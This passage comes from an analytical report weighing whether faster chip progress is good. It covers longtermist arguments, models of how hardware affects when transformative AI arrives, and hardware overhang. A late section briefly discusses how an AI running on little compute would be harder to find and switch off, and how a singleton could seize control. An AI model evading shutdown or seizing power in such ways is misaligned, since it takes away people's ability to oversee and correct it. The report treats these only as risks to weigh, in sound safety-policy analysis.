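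To estimate the benefits, he assumes that past trends continue and that research takes 20 years to turn into technology. He estimates that 40 years of progress at 1% a year makes a person's life about 20% to 30% better. He checked this against his own life. Remote work saves him 90 minutes on each day he would once have commuted, he has far more music and film to choose from, and some people he knows would have died without recent medicine. He found the 20% to 30% estimate plausible, along with a return of about $70 for each dollar spent on science.

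In Clancy's analysis, the harm from faster science comes from what he calls a "time of perils". *Report on the desirability of science given new biotech*, his summary of the work, explains that he assumes this period begins at some point in the future. Once it begins, people can misuse advanced biotechnology, and everyone faces a higher annual risk. Faster science brings the period forward, which means more years of danger within any given span of time. Clancy takes the size of the danger from a forecasting tournament involving subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

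He also discounts the future by 2% a year to account for uncertainty, not because he thinks later people matter less. He estimates a 1 in 50 chance each year of a change so great, such as a catastrophe or the arrival of transformative AI, that past trends stop being a guide to the effects of science. He has no idea whether today's research policy helps or harms after such a change.

Clancy finds that the returns to science are strongly positive if he sets aside the possibility that new biotechnology ends civilisation. If he includes it, whether they are still positive depends on whose forecasts he uses and how much weight he gives to the long run. Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about how likely that outcome is.

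A simplified calculation with his inputs shows why the long run matters so much. A 20% to 30% improvement over 40 years is roughly 0.5% a year. If an extra year of science makes life 0.5% better for the 50 years that past trends last on average, the benefit is worth a quarter of a year of life at today's standard. Ending civilisation would lose all 50 years, so an extra year in the time of perils cancels the benefit if it carries a 0.5% chance of ending civilisation. For someone who counts a million future years, a 0.000025% chance is enough to cancel the benefit, or 0.0025% if the benefit were 100 times larger.

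Better science could also make the dangerous period safer. Clancy tested this by assuming that a year of research would lower the new danger by about as much as it lowers people's overall risk of death. The effect was too small to change his results. Scientists can move quickly to a new problem. During the COVID-19 pandemic, about one paper in 20 was related to the disease, but the research behind the vaccines had taken decades.

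It may also be too late to avoid the danger by slowing science. Published work may already contain the knowledge needed to make terrible pathogens once AI can put it together. Clancy gives this about a 50% chance. If so, slowing science would give up its benefits without delaying the time of perils, and speeding it up would be better. Hardware could still affect when that time begins, because better chips bring forward the AI that assembles the knowledge.

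### Threats from outside

Christiano's argument is weakest for dangers whose timing does not depend on human progress. One reader of his essay thought that external threats, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and a hostile alien civilisation, matter more in the long run than threats created by people. Christiano estimated the risk from these external threats at less than 0.01% a year. The reader replied that even 0.01% is large if progress continues for another thousand years, because it implies about a 10% chance over that time of an event whose outcome depends on how advanced humanity is.

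The arithmetic is right, but 10% is the chance that such an event happens at all during those thousand years. Suppose that humanity becomes safe from outside threats once it reaches a certain level of technology. Reaching that level one year sooner avoids one year of risk, or 0.01 percentage points, whether it would otherwise have taken 1,000 years or 10,000. Christiano made this point in the exchange, and the reader largely accepted it. A permanent 1% speed-up would cut about ten years from the 1,000-year path and avoid 0.1 percentage points of risk, though hardly anyone could speed up all of civilisation by 1%.

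Even 0.01% a year is probably too high an estimate of the risk from natural disasters. Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk nearer 0.0001% a year. The fossil record is no guide to the risk from aliens, but Christiano thinks they are very unlikely to arrive in the short period when a little extra technology would make the difference. The universe is billions of years old, and their first visit would have to fall within a particular few thousand years.

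The two still disagreed about what people can change. Christiano argued that cutting the risk from natural disasters by 1% for a year is worth about as much as speeding up all progress by 1% for a year, and should take far fewer resources because so few people work on it. The reader doubted that anyone knows how to do such targeted work well, whereas people have clearly sped up progress before. This is a fair objection to vague plans for steering the future, but it is less convincing for asteroids, since astronomers already know how to look for them.

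### Betting on the better futures

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* accepts Ord's framework but still recommends speeding up progress. It argues mainly that futures with a fixed end date are probably much better than those in which people destroy themselves. A civilisation that lasts until the stars burn out has probably spread widely and governed itself wisely, while one that destroys itself was probably confined to one planet, badly run, or both. If the two kinds of future are equally likely, the essay argues, we should speed up progress because that is the best choice in the better kind.

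The essay raises an objection to its own argument. If futures in which people destroy themselves are 15 times as likely as other futures, and those other futures are only 10 times as valuable, the argument supports slowing down.

Neither comparison uses quite the right quantities. In Ord's formulas, the value of an advancement doesn't depend on the total value of the future. If the end moves with progress, humanity loses one year at today's level. If the end date is fixed, it gains the difference in value between a final year and a present one. With odds of 15 to 1 against a fixed end date, *q* is 1/16, so an advancement is good on average if final years are more than 16 times as good as present ones. A future with many settled star systems could easily meet that condition. But a future that is valuable only because it lasts a long time gives no extra reason for speed.

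The defence is therefore stronger than its author's objection suggests, but it works only if faster progress doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. In the example from the table, moving progress forward by a year gained 9 out of about 10 million. An increase of one in a million in the risk of extinction would cancel that gain. The essay itself says that people who do things quickly usually reflect less and make more mistakes.

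The essay also cites two arguments by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that speed can lower the total risk. Faster progress means spending less time at each dangerous level of technology, and richer people may be willing to pay more for safety. The first argument can be powerful for state risks, which add up over the time spent at a stage. If humanity runs a 0.01% risk of extinction each year at its present stage, skipping a year of that stage is worth about 1,000 in the example, compared with 9 for an extra year on the plateau. But the argument doesn't apply to a step risk, which people have to face however early it comes.

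Defenders of progress sometimes argue instead that if a society stops advancing, its institutions decay and its population shrinks until it is more vulnerable to everything. Ord agrees that his argument does not refute this one, because progress may be far better than stagnation even if faster progress is no better than slower progress. But a slowdown in chips alone would fall far short of general stagnation.

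### Changing the order of technologies

Real policies never speed up everything equally. Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of speeding up or slowing everything. Christiano extends the idea to knowledge and institutions, and thinks this kind of progress is about ten times as important as progress overall.

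An example shows why order can matter so much. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 30 years and a defence against it in 32, and each year without the defence carries a 1% risk of extinction. The total risk is about 2%. If everything comes a year earlier, the gap and the risk stay the same. If a policy brings the danger forward by a year but the defence by only six months, the gap grows to two and a half years and the risk to about 2.5%. That increase of half a percentage point is about 5,000 times as large as the one-in-a-million benefit of advancing all progress by a year.

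As Forethought points out, the principle implies that if speeding up everything would be bad and speeding up some parts would be good, then speeding up the remaining parts must be even worse than speeding up everything. Ord suspects that the good parts include moral and institutional progress, and that the rest might include much of science, technology and economic growth. Christiano similarly guesses that progress in the social sciences helps on balance and that progress in the hard sciences makes the order of events slightly worse.

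It is also hard to know in advance which technologies are protective. Early nuclear physicists might have guessed their work would lead to large explosives, but they didn't know it would produce weapons able to destroy whole cities. This problem is severe for hardware because better chips speed up many technologies at once, and nobody can easily restrict the improvement to the good ones. For example, the same chips can help a laboratory design a vaccine or a pathogen.

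Even growth that looks uniform can change the order of events, because some things don't speed up with the economy. In a debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about AI, argued that faster economic growth makes a good outcome from AI less likely. A richer world can employ more researchers at once, but some theoretical work needs one person to build on another's results, and that takes years however many people join in. Christiano replied that several harmful things don't speed up with growth. Wars don't become proportionally more frequent when the economy grows faster, so fewer of them happen before any given technology arrives. People don't age faster either, so they can learn more in a lifetime.

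Both effects seem real, but it is unclear which is larger. Yudkowsky's point is stronger for hardware than for growth in general. Faster chips directly help people train larger AI systems, but they do less to improve schools, prevent wars or shorten the time it takes to understand a difficult idea.

Someone who accepts Christiano's argument can still value cheaper phones and better weather forecasts, and think a slowdown would be a real loss for a century or more. In the sum from the start of the report, *B* would be large for the next few generations but close to zero as a share of the whole future. The timing of AI would matter only if it changed relative to something else, such as research on how to control AI or the ability of governments to respond. If better chips brought all of these forward by two years, the long-run effect would be nearly zero. But if they brought AI forward by two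 years and everything else by one, people would have a year less to prepare, and Bostrom's reasons for wanting slower hardware would apply.

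## How far hardware progress changes the date of transformative AI

Bostrom's argument for slower hardware progress and the case for fast progress for the sake of people alive today both depend on how long a hardware slowdown would delay AI. We can't measure that delay directly, because nobody knows how much computation transformative AI will take. But we can estimate how much of AI's growth comes from better chips, and how much longer the same progress would take if chips improved more slowly.

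### What drives the growth

A developer can use more compute in training by buying more chips, buying faster ones or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how quickly the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs have each grown for leading models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | About a quarter |
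| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | About two-fifths |
| Length of the training run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | About a third |

The factors multiply, so the last column compares their logarithms. The product of the factors is about 3.6, somewhat below Epoch's direct estimate of 4.2 for the growth in training compute, because some models lack figures for one or more factors.

A faster chip may also cost more, so its price-performance may not rise as much as its speed. Training costs provide a rough check. On Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard, the cost of training frontier language models grows 3.5-fold a year and the compute grows fivefold, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year. That is close to the recent growth in the price-performance of AI chips. By either method, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute.

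Developers are still increasing their budgets quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's spending on compute about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Training runs have less room to get longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. Without the growth in run length, the direct estimate of 4.2 would drop to about 2.7.

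Better software also lets developers get the same performance from less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a developer uses five times as much compute and the software becomes three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

Software efficiency is the hardest part to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that it grows about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to about 37. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. That decline reflects cheaper hardware and economic forces as well as software progress.

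If software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year and training compute grows fivefold, better chips account for about 14% of the growth in effective compute. Across the confidence interval for software efficiency growth, that share ranges from about 8% to 17%. Hardware progress is therefore a minor part of current AI progress, though it would matter more if the other sources of growth slowed.

### A hardware slowdown in two cases

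Suppose that transformative AI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. Let *p* be the yearly growth factor for production, which here covers both the number of chips and the length of training runs. Let *h* be the factor for hardware progress and *s* the factor for software. The number of years until developers reach the target is

*ln(10,000) ÷ (ln p + ln h + ln s)*

The table shows what happens in two cases if hardware gains drop from 1.4 to 1.2 times a year.

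| | Fast growth | Slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production, per year | 2.5× | 1.1× |
| Software, per year | 3× | 2× |
| Years to the target with hardware gains of 1.4× | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Years to the target with hardware gains of 1.2× | 4.2 | 9.5 |
| Delay | About 3 months | About 16 months |

The inputs are illustrative. The fast case resembles recent years, since Epoch's factors for the number of chips and the length of runs multiply to about 2.6. In the slow case, budgets have almost stopped growing and software research has become less productive.

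The same cut causes a delay almost five times as long in the slow case, for two reasons. Hardware supplies about 30% of the growth in the slow case, compared with 14% in the fast case, so losing part of it slows progress by a larger proportion. The slow case also takes about twice as long even without the cut, so the delay has more time to accumulate. If hardware progress stopped, the delay would be about eight months in the fast case and three and a half years in the slow one.

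The length of the delay depends less on the choice of target than on when the slowdown begins. A target of 100 times today's effective compute would halve both delays, and a target of a million times would increase them by half. If a funder stopped supporting chip research today, buyers might not notice a difference for several years, because new chips would still be based on earlier research. With a lag of three years, the delay shrinks to less than a month in the fast case and about ten months in the slow one.

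### Hardware in forecasting models

Forecasters have long used hardware to predict when powerful AI will arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, traces the method back to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their predictions on how many operations per second a human brain performs. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

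In her 2020 forecast, described in *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra multiplied computation per dollar, spending on the largest training run and software efficiency, and assumed that each would grow exponentially before levelling off. She thought the largest plausible budget could reach 1% of the largest economy's output, and compared it to the budgets of the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She assumed that better software would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Her median date for transformative AI was 2050.

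Hardware matters a great deal in the later decades of such a forecast. Once spending reaches its ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the economy, which Cotra put at about 3% a year. If software efficiency and computation per dollar then both double every two and a half years, hardware supplies almost half of the growth in effective compute. In 2020, these conditions seemed likely to hold for most of the century.

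Tom Davidson's later compute-centric model adds the effect of AI on research. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks, then estimates how much more effective compute is needed to go from AI that can do 20% of them to AI that can do them all. With Davidson's settings, the model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and software both improved faster than he expected, and newer data moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. The shift in Davidson's result shows that the date depends heavily on how fast compute and software improve, but it doesn't show how much of the shift comes from better chips.

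Recent forecasts often use time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines an AI's time horizon as the length of software task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolates the growth in time horizons to estimate when AI will be able to do tasks that take people a month. That date would be 4.8 years later if time horizons took twice as long to double, but only 0.6 years later if the current time horizon were half as long. By the same logic, a lasting slowdown in hardware should matter much more than a temporary setback such as a year of shortages. The paper predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that extra investment in software will make up for part of the loss.

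Whitfill and colleagues estimate how large the effect could be. In their model, time horizons depend on effective compute, and software improves as researchers use more compute for experiments. The growth rates are related as follows:

*growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + k × growth of experimental compute)*

Here *γ* is about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The factor *k* is the long-run growth in software efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

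If OpenAI's spending on compute follows its own projections, in which growth slows around 2028, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests, because more of the remaining progress would happen after the slowdown.

All of this delay comes from slower growth in spending, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Their model implies that if hardware improved 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, time horizons would grow about 10% more slowly, assuming compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year. If better chips were the only source of growth in compute, the slowdown would be 46%.

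The paper's evidence for the relationship is suggestive but limited. It compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to keep training methods nearly constant. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The gains seemed to level off for the largest models. If that pattern is real, a slowdown would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years, rather than the two years in the main forecast.

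The model assumes that time horizons double every seven months, but since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to four. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works with Lifland at the AI Futures Project, thinks the most likely reason is that companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models through trial and error. If growth in total compute did not also speed up, time horizons are not strictly proportional to compute. The forecast dates may well be too late, but the model is still useful for comparing faster and slower growth in compute.

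In its new model, the AI Futures Project puts the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that far outperforms a leading company's whole programming staff, almost five years later than in its old one. Slower projected growth in compute and staff accounts for about one year of the difference, and counting experimental compute as an input to research accounts for about another. These are large effects, but neither measures the effect of chip progress alone.

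### What happens when budgets stop growing so fast

The slow case may become realistic after about 2028. Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems is growing about 3.55-fold a year. Better price-performance supplies a factor of 1.4, and higher spending must supply the rest. He puts the cost of a leading system at $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same rate of growth, one would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which he doubts anyone would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

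Nesov expects training systems to become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028. If budgets then stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4 times a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

In this scenario, compute grows only as fast as hardware improves. If chips improved by only 1.2 times a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 42 years instead of 23. Software progress makes the difference much smaller. If software efficiency doubled every year, effective compute would grow 2,000-fold in 7.4 years with the faster hardware and 8.7 years with the slower.

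One reader of Nesov's essay thought he had exaggerated the slowdown. The reader guessed that the physical output of chips would keep growing 1.3-fold a year and their efficiency 1.2-fold. Compute would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. The reader added that chip designers might have to accept lower profits once demand stopped surging. Nesov replied that eliminating those profits would cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which would save less than three years.

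The slowdown could also be worse than Nesov suggests. Chip companies pay for their increasingly expensive research out of their sales. If sales levelled off, research budgets probably would too, and the gains of 1.4 times a year might not continue. Slower spending would then slow hardware progress, making the two harder to treat separately.

Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that investment, energy use and compute can probably keep growing at their current rates until 2030, unless something like investor sentiment changes. But an Epoch AI essay on lead times predicts that growth will slow soon, because larger projects take longer to build and investors unsure of their returns will want to see results from one project before they pay for the next.

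A leading developer's compute can also grow faster than the world's total if the developer takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that until the end of 2027 the global total will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share 1.5-fold, or 3.4-fold combined. The share can't keep growing that fast for long, because a 15% share that grew by half each year would reach 100% in less than five years.

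There are already signs of financial strain. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track in June 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings. Profitable AI products could still justify doing so, so the trend is stronger evidence that budgets have a limit than that companies have reached it.

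Forecasts of such limits often look too early now. Ryan Carey estimated in 2018 that the trend in spending would end within 3.5 to 10 years. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later warned that training costs, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors would slow the growth of compute, and that the slowdown might already have begun. Training compute has still kept growing quickly.

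Spending seems very likely to slow eventually, but the slowdown may come after transformative AI. If transformative AI is coming before 2030, hardware research starting today will hardly affect the date, but if it is coming around 2045, hardware could change the date by years. If the fast and slow cases are equally likely, the cut to 1.2 causes an average delay of about nine months, more than four-fifths of which comes from the slow case.

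### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

The two cases assume that developers' budgets don't depend on how good the chips are. If better chips make AI products more profitable, hardware progress also increases those budgets, and a slowdown reduces growth by more than hardware's direct share. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% fall in the price of computation raises the amount people buy by about 1.5%, so total spending rises.

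With that elasticity and the same initial growth as before, the cut in hardware gains delays the target by about five months in the fast case and 25 months in the slow one. If the elasticity is only 0.5, the delays fall to less than two months and about seven months. Developers in a race might behave this way, because they would spend more to make up for disappointing chips rather than fall behind.

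Demand seems to be elastic, since the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen quickly in recent years while the leading developers have spent several times more on compute each year. But models also gained new abilities in those years, which would have raised demand even at constant prices. The elasticity could be well above one today and much lower once companies approach the limits of what they can borrow.

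### Compute as an input to software research

Software efficiency also depends on hardware, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. They might train dozens of small models to see whether a new method works, then try the best version on a larger one. With less compute, they have to run fewer or smaller tests.

In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, *k* measures this effect, which depends on how much extra compute speeds up research and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. They cite an estimate for OpenAI in which software efficiency grows 0.95% for each 1% growth in research inputs. If compute were the only input, *k* would be 0.95. In a version that also counts researchers, compute gets about a third of the weight and *k* is about 0.31.

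| Effect of slower hardware on software | Delay with fast growth | Delay with slow growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 16 months |
| Compute has a third of the weight | 4 months | 22 months |
| Compute is the only input | 7 months | 36 months |

These figures assume that software research slows immediately, which is unlikely. Another reader of Nesov's essay guessed, with low confidence, that if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff, software progress would take two or three years to slow by half. Researchers would still have ideas to test and would find better uses for the machines they had. In the fast case, developers might reach the target before most of this slowdown occurred, so the first row is probably closest to the truth. In the slow case, the slowdown has time to build up, so a delay of around two years seems more realistic than 16 months.

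### AI that helps to design chips

AI could also speed up hardware progress. Davidson's model includes this feedback, and it may become important once AI can do most of a chip engineer's work. Suppose AI doubled the rate of hardware progress in the last two years before the target, so that chips improved by a factor of 1.96 a year (1.4 × 1.4) instead of 1.4. Developers would reach the target about three months sooner in the fast case and five to six months sooner in the slow one.

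New chip designs take time to have any effect, because manufacturers have to make the chips and developers have to install them. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch. If AI became good at designing chips only a year before transformative AI arrived, few of its designs would be in use by then. AI can improve software much faster, since a developer can try a new training method on existing machines the same day.

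The AI Futures Project's model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production. It gives a 43% chance that the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes less than three years. Lifland raises this to 60%, and one of his main reasons is that automated chip research and production could make a substantial difference within about a year. Automating hardware work therefore seems more likely to affect what happens after AI has automated much of AI research than when it does so.

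### Whether software could carry progress alone

Some researchers think AI could become far more capable without further improvement in hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. Developers could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers would improve AI software, which would produce better automated researchers, and so on. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop keeps accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips.

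The loop accelerates only if software improvements outpace the growing difficulty of finding more. Eth and Davidson find that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. As one example of software progress, the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system at a constant level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. If software kept improving faster than research effort grew after AI took over the research, each round of improvement would speed up the next.

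The main objection is that automated researchers would still have to share a limited amount of compute. A company with a million of them but only enough machines for a thousand large experiments might get little from the other 999,000. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections but doesn't find it convincing, and sees a good chance that compute won't prevent the acceleration. Eth and Davidson suggest that one way around the problem is better software, which also makes experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed stock of machines can run more of them.

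This reply works only if the important experiments become cheaper too. Some methods help small models but fail on large ones, so researchers may have to test new methods near the scale of the most advanced systems. If those systems keep growing, the tests can remain expensive even as a test of a given size gets cheaper. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute alone limits software research. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so their forecasts aren't evidence against one.

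The AI Futures Project's model lies between the two positions. The project used it to test whether AI that gets better at choosing research directions and experiments could keep speeding up research without more compute or better coding. With the median settings, each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 13 years in the median case, or about 20 months if each took 30% less time than the one before.

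Limits other than compute could also slow automated research. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers would be limited by how well they could divide the work and combine the results. This resembles Yudkowsky's point that some ideas have to come after others. If Trammell is right, neither more chips nor more automated researchers would help much at that stage.

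The existing evidence can't settle the dispute. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise and that researchers should run experiments to improve it. One useful test would be to give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare the improvements they find.

Hardware would still matter to the date of transformative AI even if there were a software intelligence explosion, because developers would first have to build AI that could do the research. Slower hardware progress could delay that AI, but would add little delay afterwards unless compute still limited research. If that AI required only 100 times today's effective compute, the cut in hardware gains would delay it by less than two months in the fast case and about eight months in the slow one.

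## Whether stored-up computing power makes the arrival of AI more abrupt

Hardware progress can change how transformative AI arrives even if it barely changes the date. In a hardware overhang, chips accumulate while researchers look for a missing idea in software, so once they find it, many copies of the new AI can run immediately. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* also describes the opposite case, in which the software is ready before the hardware to run it is cheap. The first powerful AI is then very expensive, so it stays rare for a while.

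The number of copies that can run at once is

*N = C ÷ c*

where *C* is the available compute and *c* is the compute that one copy needs, both in operations per second. Suppose that *C* is 10²¹ and *c* is 10¹⁵. If the software existed today, a million copies could run. If the breakthrough comes three years later and the stock of compute doubles every year, *C* is eight times as large and eight million copies can run.

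Suppose better chips supply a factor of 1.4 in each doubling and larger purchases supply the rest. The last column of the table assumes that purchases keep growing but chips stop improving.

| When the software arrives | Copies if compute doubles yearly | Copies if chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 million | 1 million |
| In 3 years | 8 million | 2.9 million |
| In 10 years | About 1 billion | About 35 million |

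Spare compute can also make each AI faster. Salamon (2011) pointed out that a biological mind runs at a fixed rate, while an AI can think faster on faster hardware. If software is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI might think far faster than a human.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, worked out what this implies for the arrival of AI. They started from a common argument that processing power beyond the human brain's would be cheap within decades, that the software would follow within another two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics usually attack the second step, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to program it.

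*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarises the talk in which they presented their reply. They found that better hardware had improved AI in many fields, but often by less than better software had. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. They suspected that AI depends on rare insights that have to come one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't match a thousand people working for ten.

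If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for more copies. Suppose they can run only one at first. If their compute doubles every year and the software stays the same, they will need 20 years to reach a million copies. If software is the obstacle, the million copies can run on the first day. Sandberg concludes that people who are optimistic about software should expect AI to arrive early and grow gradually at first, while pessimists should expect it to arrive late and very suddenly. He thinks it is hard to argue coherently for an arrival that is both late and smooth.

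That last claim holds only if hardware keeps improving. If progress in chips stalled and AI needed far more compute than anyone could afford, AI would come late and the first copies would still be scarce.

Chess gives some idea of how large an overhang can be. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that modern chess programs need about a hundredth of the computing power that older ones needed to play equally well, a gain equal to roughly ten years of hardware progress. In the formula, *c* fell by a factor of 100, so a machine that could run one old program could run 100 new ones. But programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines. *Measuring hardware overhang* acknowledges that old hardware may be unable to run new software at all, since a 32-bit processor, for example, can use only 4 gigabytes of memory. If AGI needs a new kind of chip, most of the existing stock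 won't count towards *C*.

### What a faster transition would change

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom saw two main drawbacks to the faster transition that an overhang would bring, besides the help that cheap hardware gives small projects. People would have less opportunity to respond, and it would be harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. An AI that can run on a thousandth of a data centre is harder to find and switch off than one that needs a whole data centre, because it can run in many more places.

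One possible benefit he counted was that a fast transition makes it more likely that a single power, which he called a singleton, ends up in charge. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI takes three months to go from human level to far beyond it, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes three years, several projects go through the transition together, and each has a reason to cut corners. A singleton could avoid that race, but the outcome would then depend on who controlled it and whether its AI did what they intended.

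Sandberg was more worried that AI would come as a surprise. After a long run of disappointing results, few people would be preparing for it when the last insight arrived. There would be little time to make the AI safe, and whoever moved first would gain so much that safety would suffer.

### Hurrying the software or slowing the chips

This could justify either building AI before the chips pile up or preventing the pile-up. Sandberg mentioned both in 2010. He suggested removing the limits on software early, though he thought this would be very hard, and "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law", though he wondered who would want that. He also suggested speeding up brain emulation, which he expected to depend more on hardware, so that it would arrive before a large overhang built up. But neuroscience might be the obstacle, in which case emulations would have an overhang too.

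In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for building AI early. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow transition to more powerful systems. An early date seemed to make coordination easier and to make a slow transition more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow transition would give people more time to learn from real systems how to make them safe.

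The part about overhang takes continued growth in compute for granted. If today's stock is *C₀*, it grows by a factor *g* each year and the software arrives after *T* years, the stock on arrival is

*C = C₀ × gᵀ*

Altman argues for reducing *T* without changing *g*, but reducing *g* would also shrink the overhang. In the example with yearly doubling, bringing the software forward from three years away to one and a half cuts the growth in copies from eightfold to 2.8-fold. Stopping improvement in chips while the software stays three years away has almost the same effect, cutting the growth to 2.9-fold, but it leaves three years to prepare instead of one and a half.

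Slower hardware would also delay the software somewhat, and compute would keep accumulating in the meantime. This would cancel the benefit in the example only if the software took 5.8 years to arrive instead of three. A delay that long seems unlikely when the software was only three years away.

So anyone who accepts Altman's reasoning about overhang has a reason not to speed up hardware progress. They can still favour early AGI if they think nobody can slow hardware progress down, but that is a reason to accept the progress, not to speed it up.

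Altman's statement also said that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they use to create new models. If hardware kept improving under such a limit, breaking it would get cheaper every year, so slower hardware progress would make the limit safer. If computing power per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $3.5 million after ten years. One reader of an essay on Altman's chip plans warned that a fixed cap lasting a decade or longer would let a rogue developer suddenly build a far more powerful AI than anyone else had.

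### Altman's plans to build more chips

A year after the statement, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion for AI chips. Daniel (2024), in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*, calculated that this was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. The journalist Garrison Lovely doubted that Altman would raise that much, but noted that even 1% would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, argued that the plan would increase the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about, and asked whether he had changed his mind.

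Altman's public replies did not answer that question. Daniel reports that Altman told his critics they could work to secure "our collective future" or write newsletters about why the effort would fail. He later told an audience at Intel that the $7 trillion figure came from an anonymous source, and denied having said that so much was needed. He added that the world would need "a lot of compute", according to Fierce Sensors' *OpenAI CEO Altman again invokes need for oversight of AI*.

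Other people offered better defences in the discussion of Lovely's essay. One reader, who works on AI chips, argued that if developers put every chip into AI clusters as soon as it is made, they learn about problems as their systems grow, and no reserve of unused chips builds up for a sudden leap. The reader also thought that new AI chips would be too specialised to run a very different kind of AI. Another participant replied that the plan would still increase the number of chips flexible enough to run many kinds of AI. If someone wants fewer red cars, a hundred new factories for blue cars don't help much, because some of what they build will also make red cars easier to produce.

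The point about continuous use is a good one, but it concerns the time before AGI. Suppose the first AGI needs all of its developer's compute to run. If that compute doubles each year, the developer will be able to run about 1,000 copies after ten years. If new factories let it quadruple each year, the developer will reach that number in five. Extra chip-making capacity might therefore bring an early AGI without an initial overhang, but it would also make the transition afterwards faster, and Altman had called a slow transition safer.

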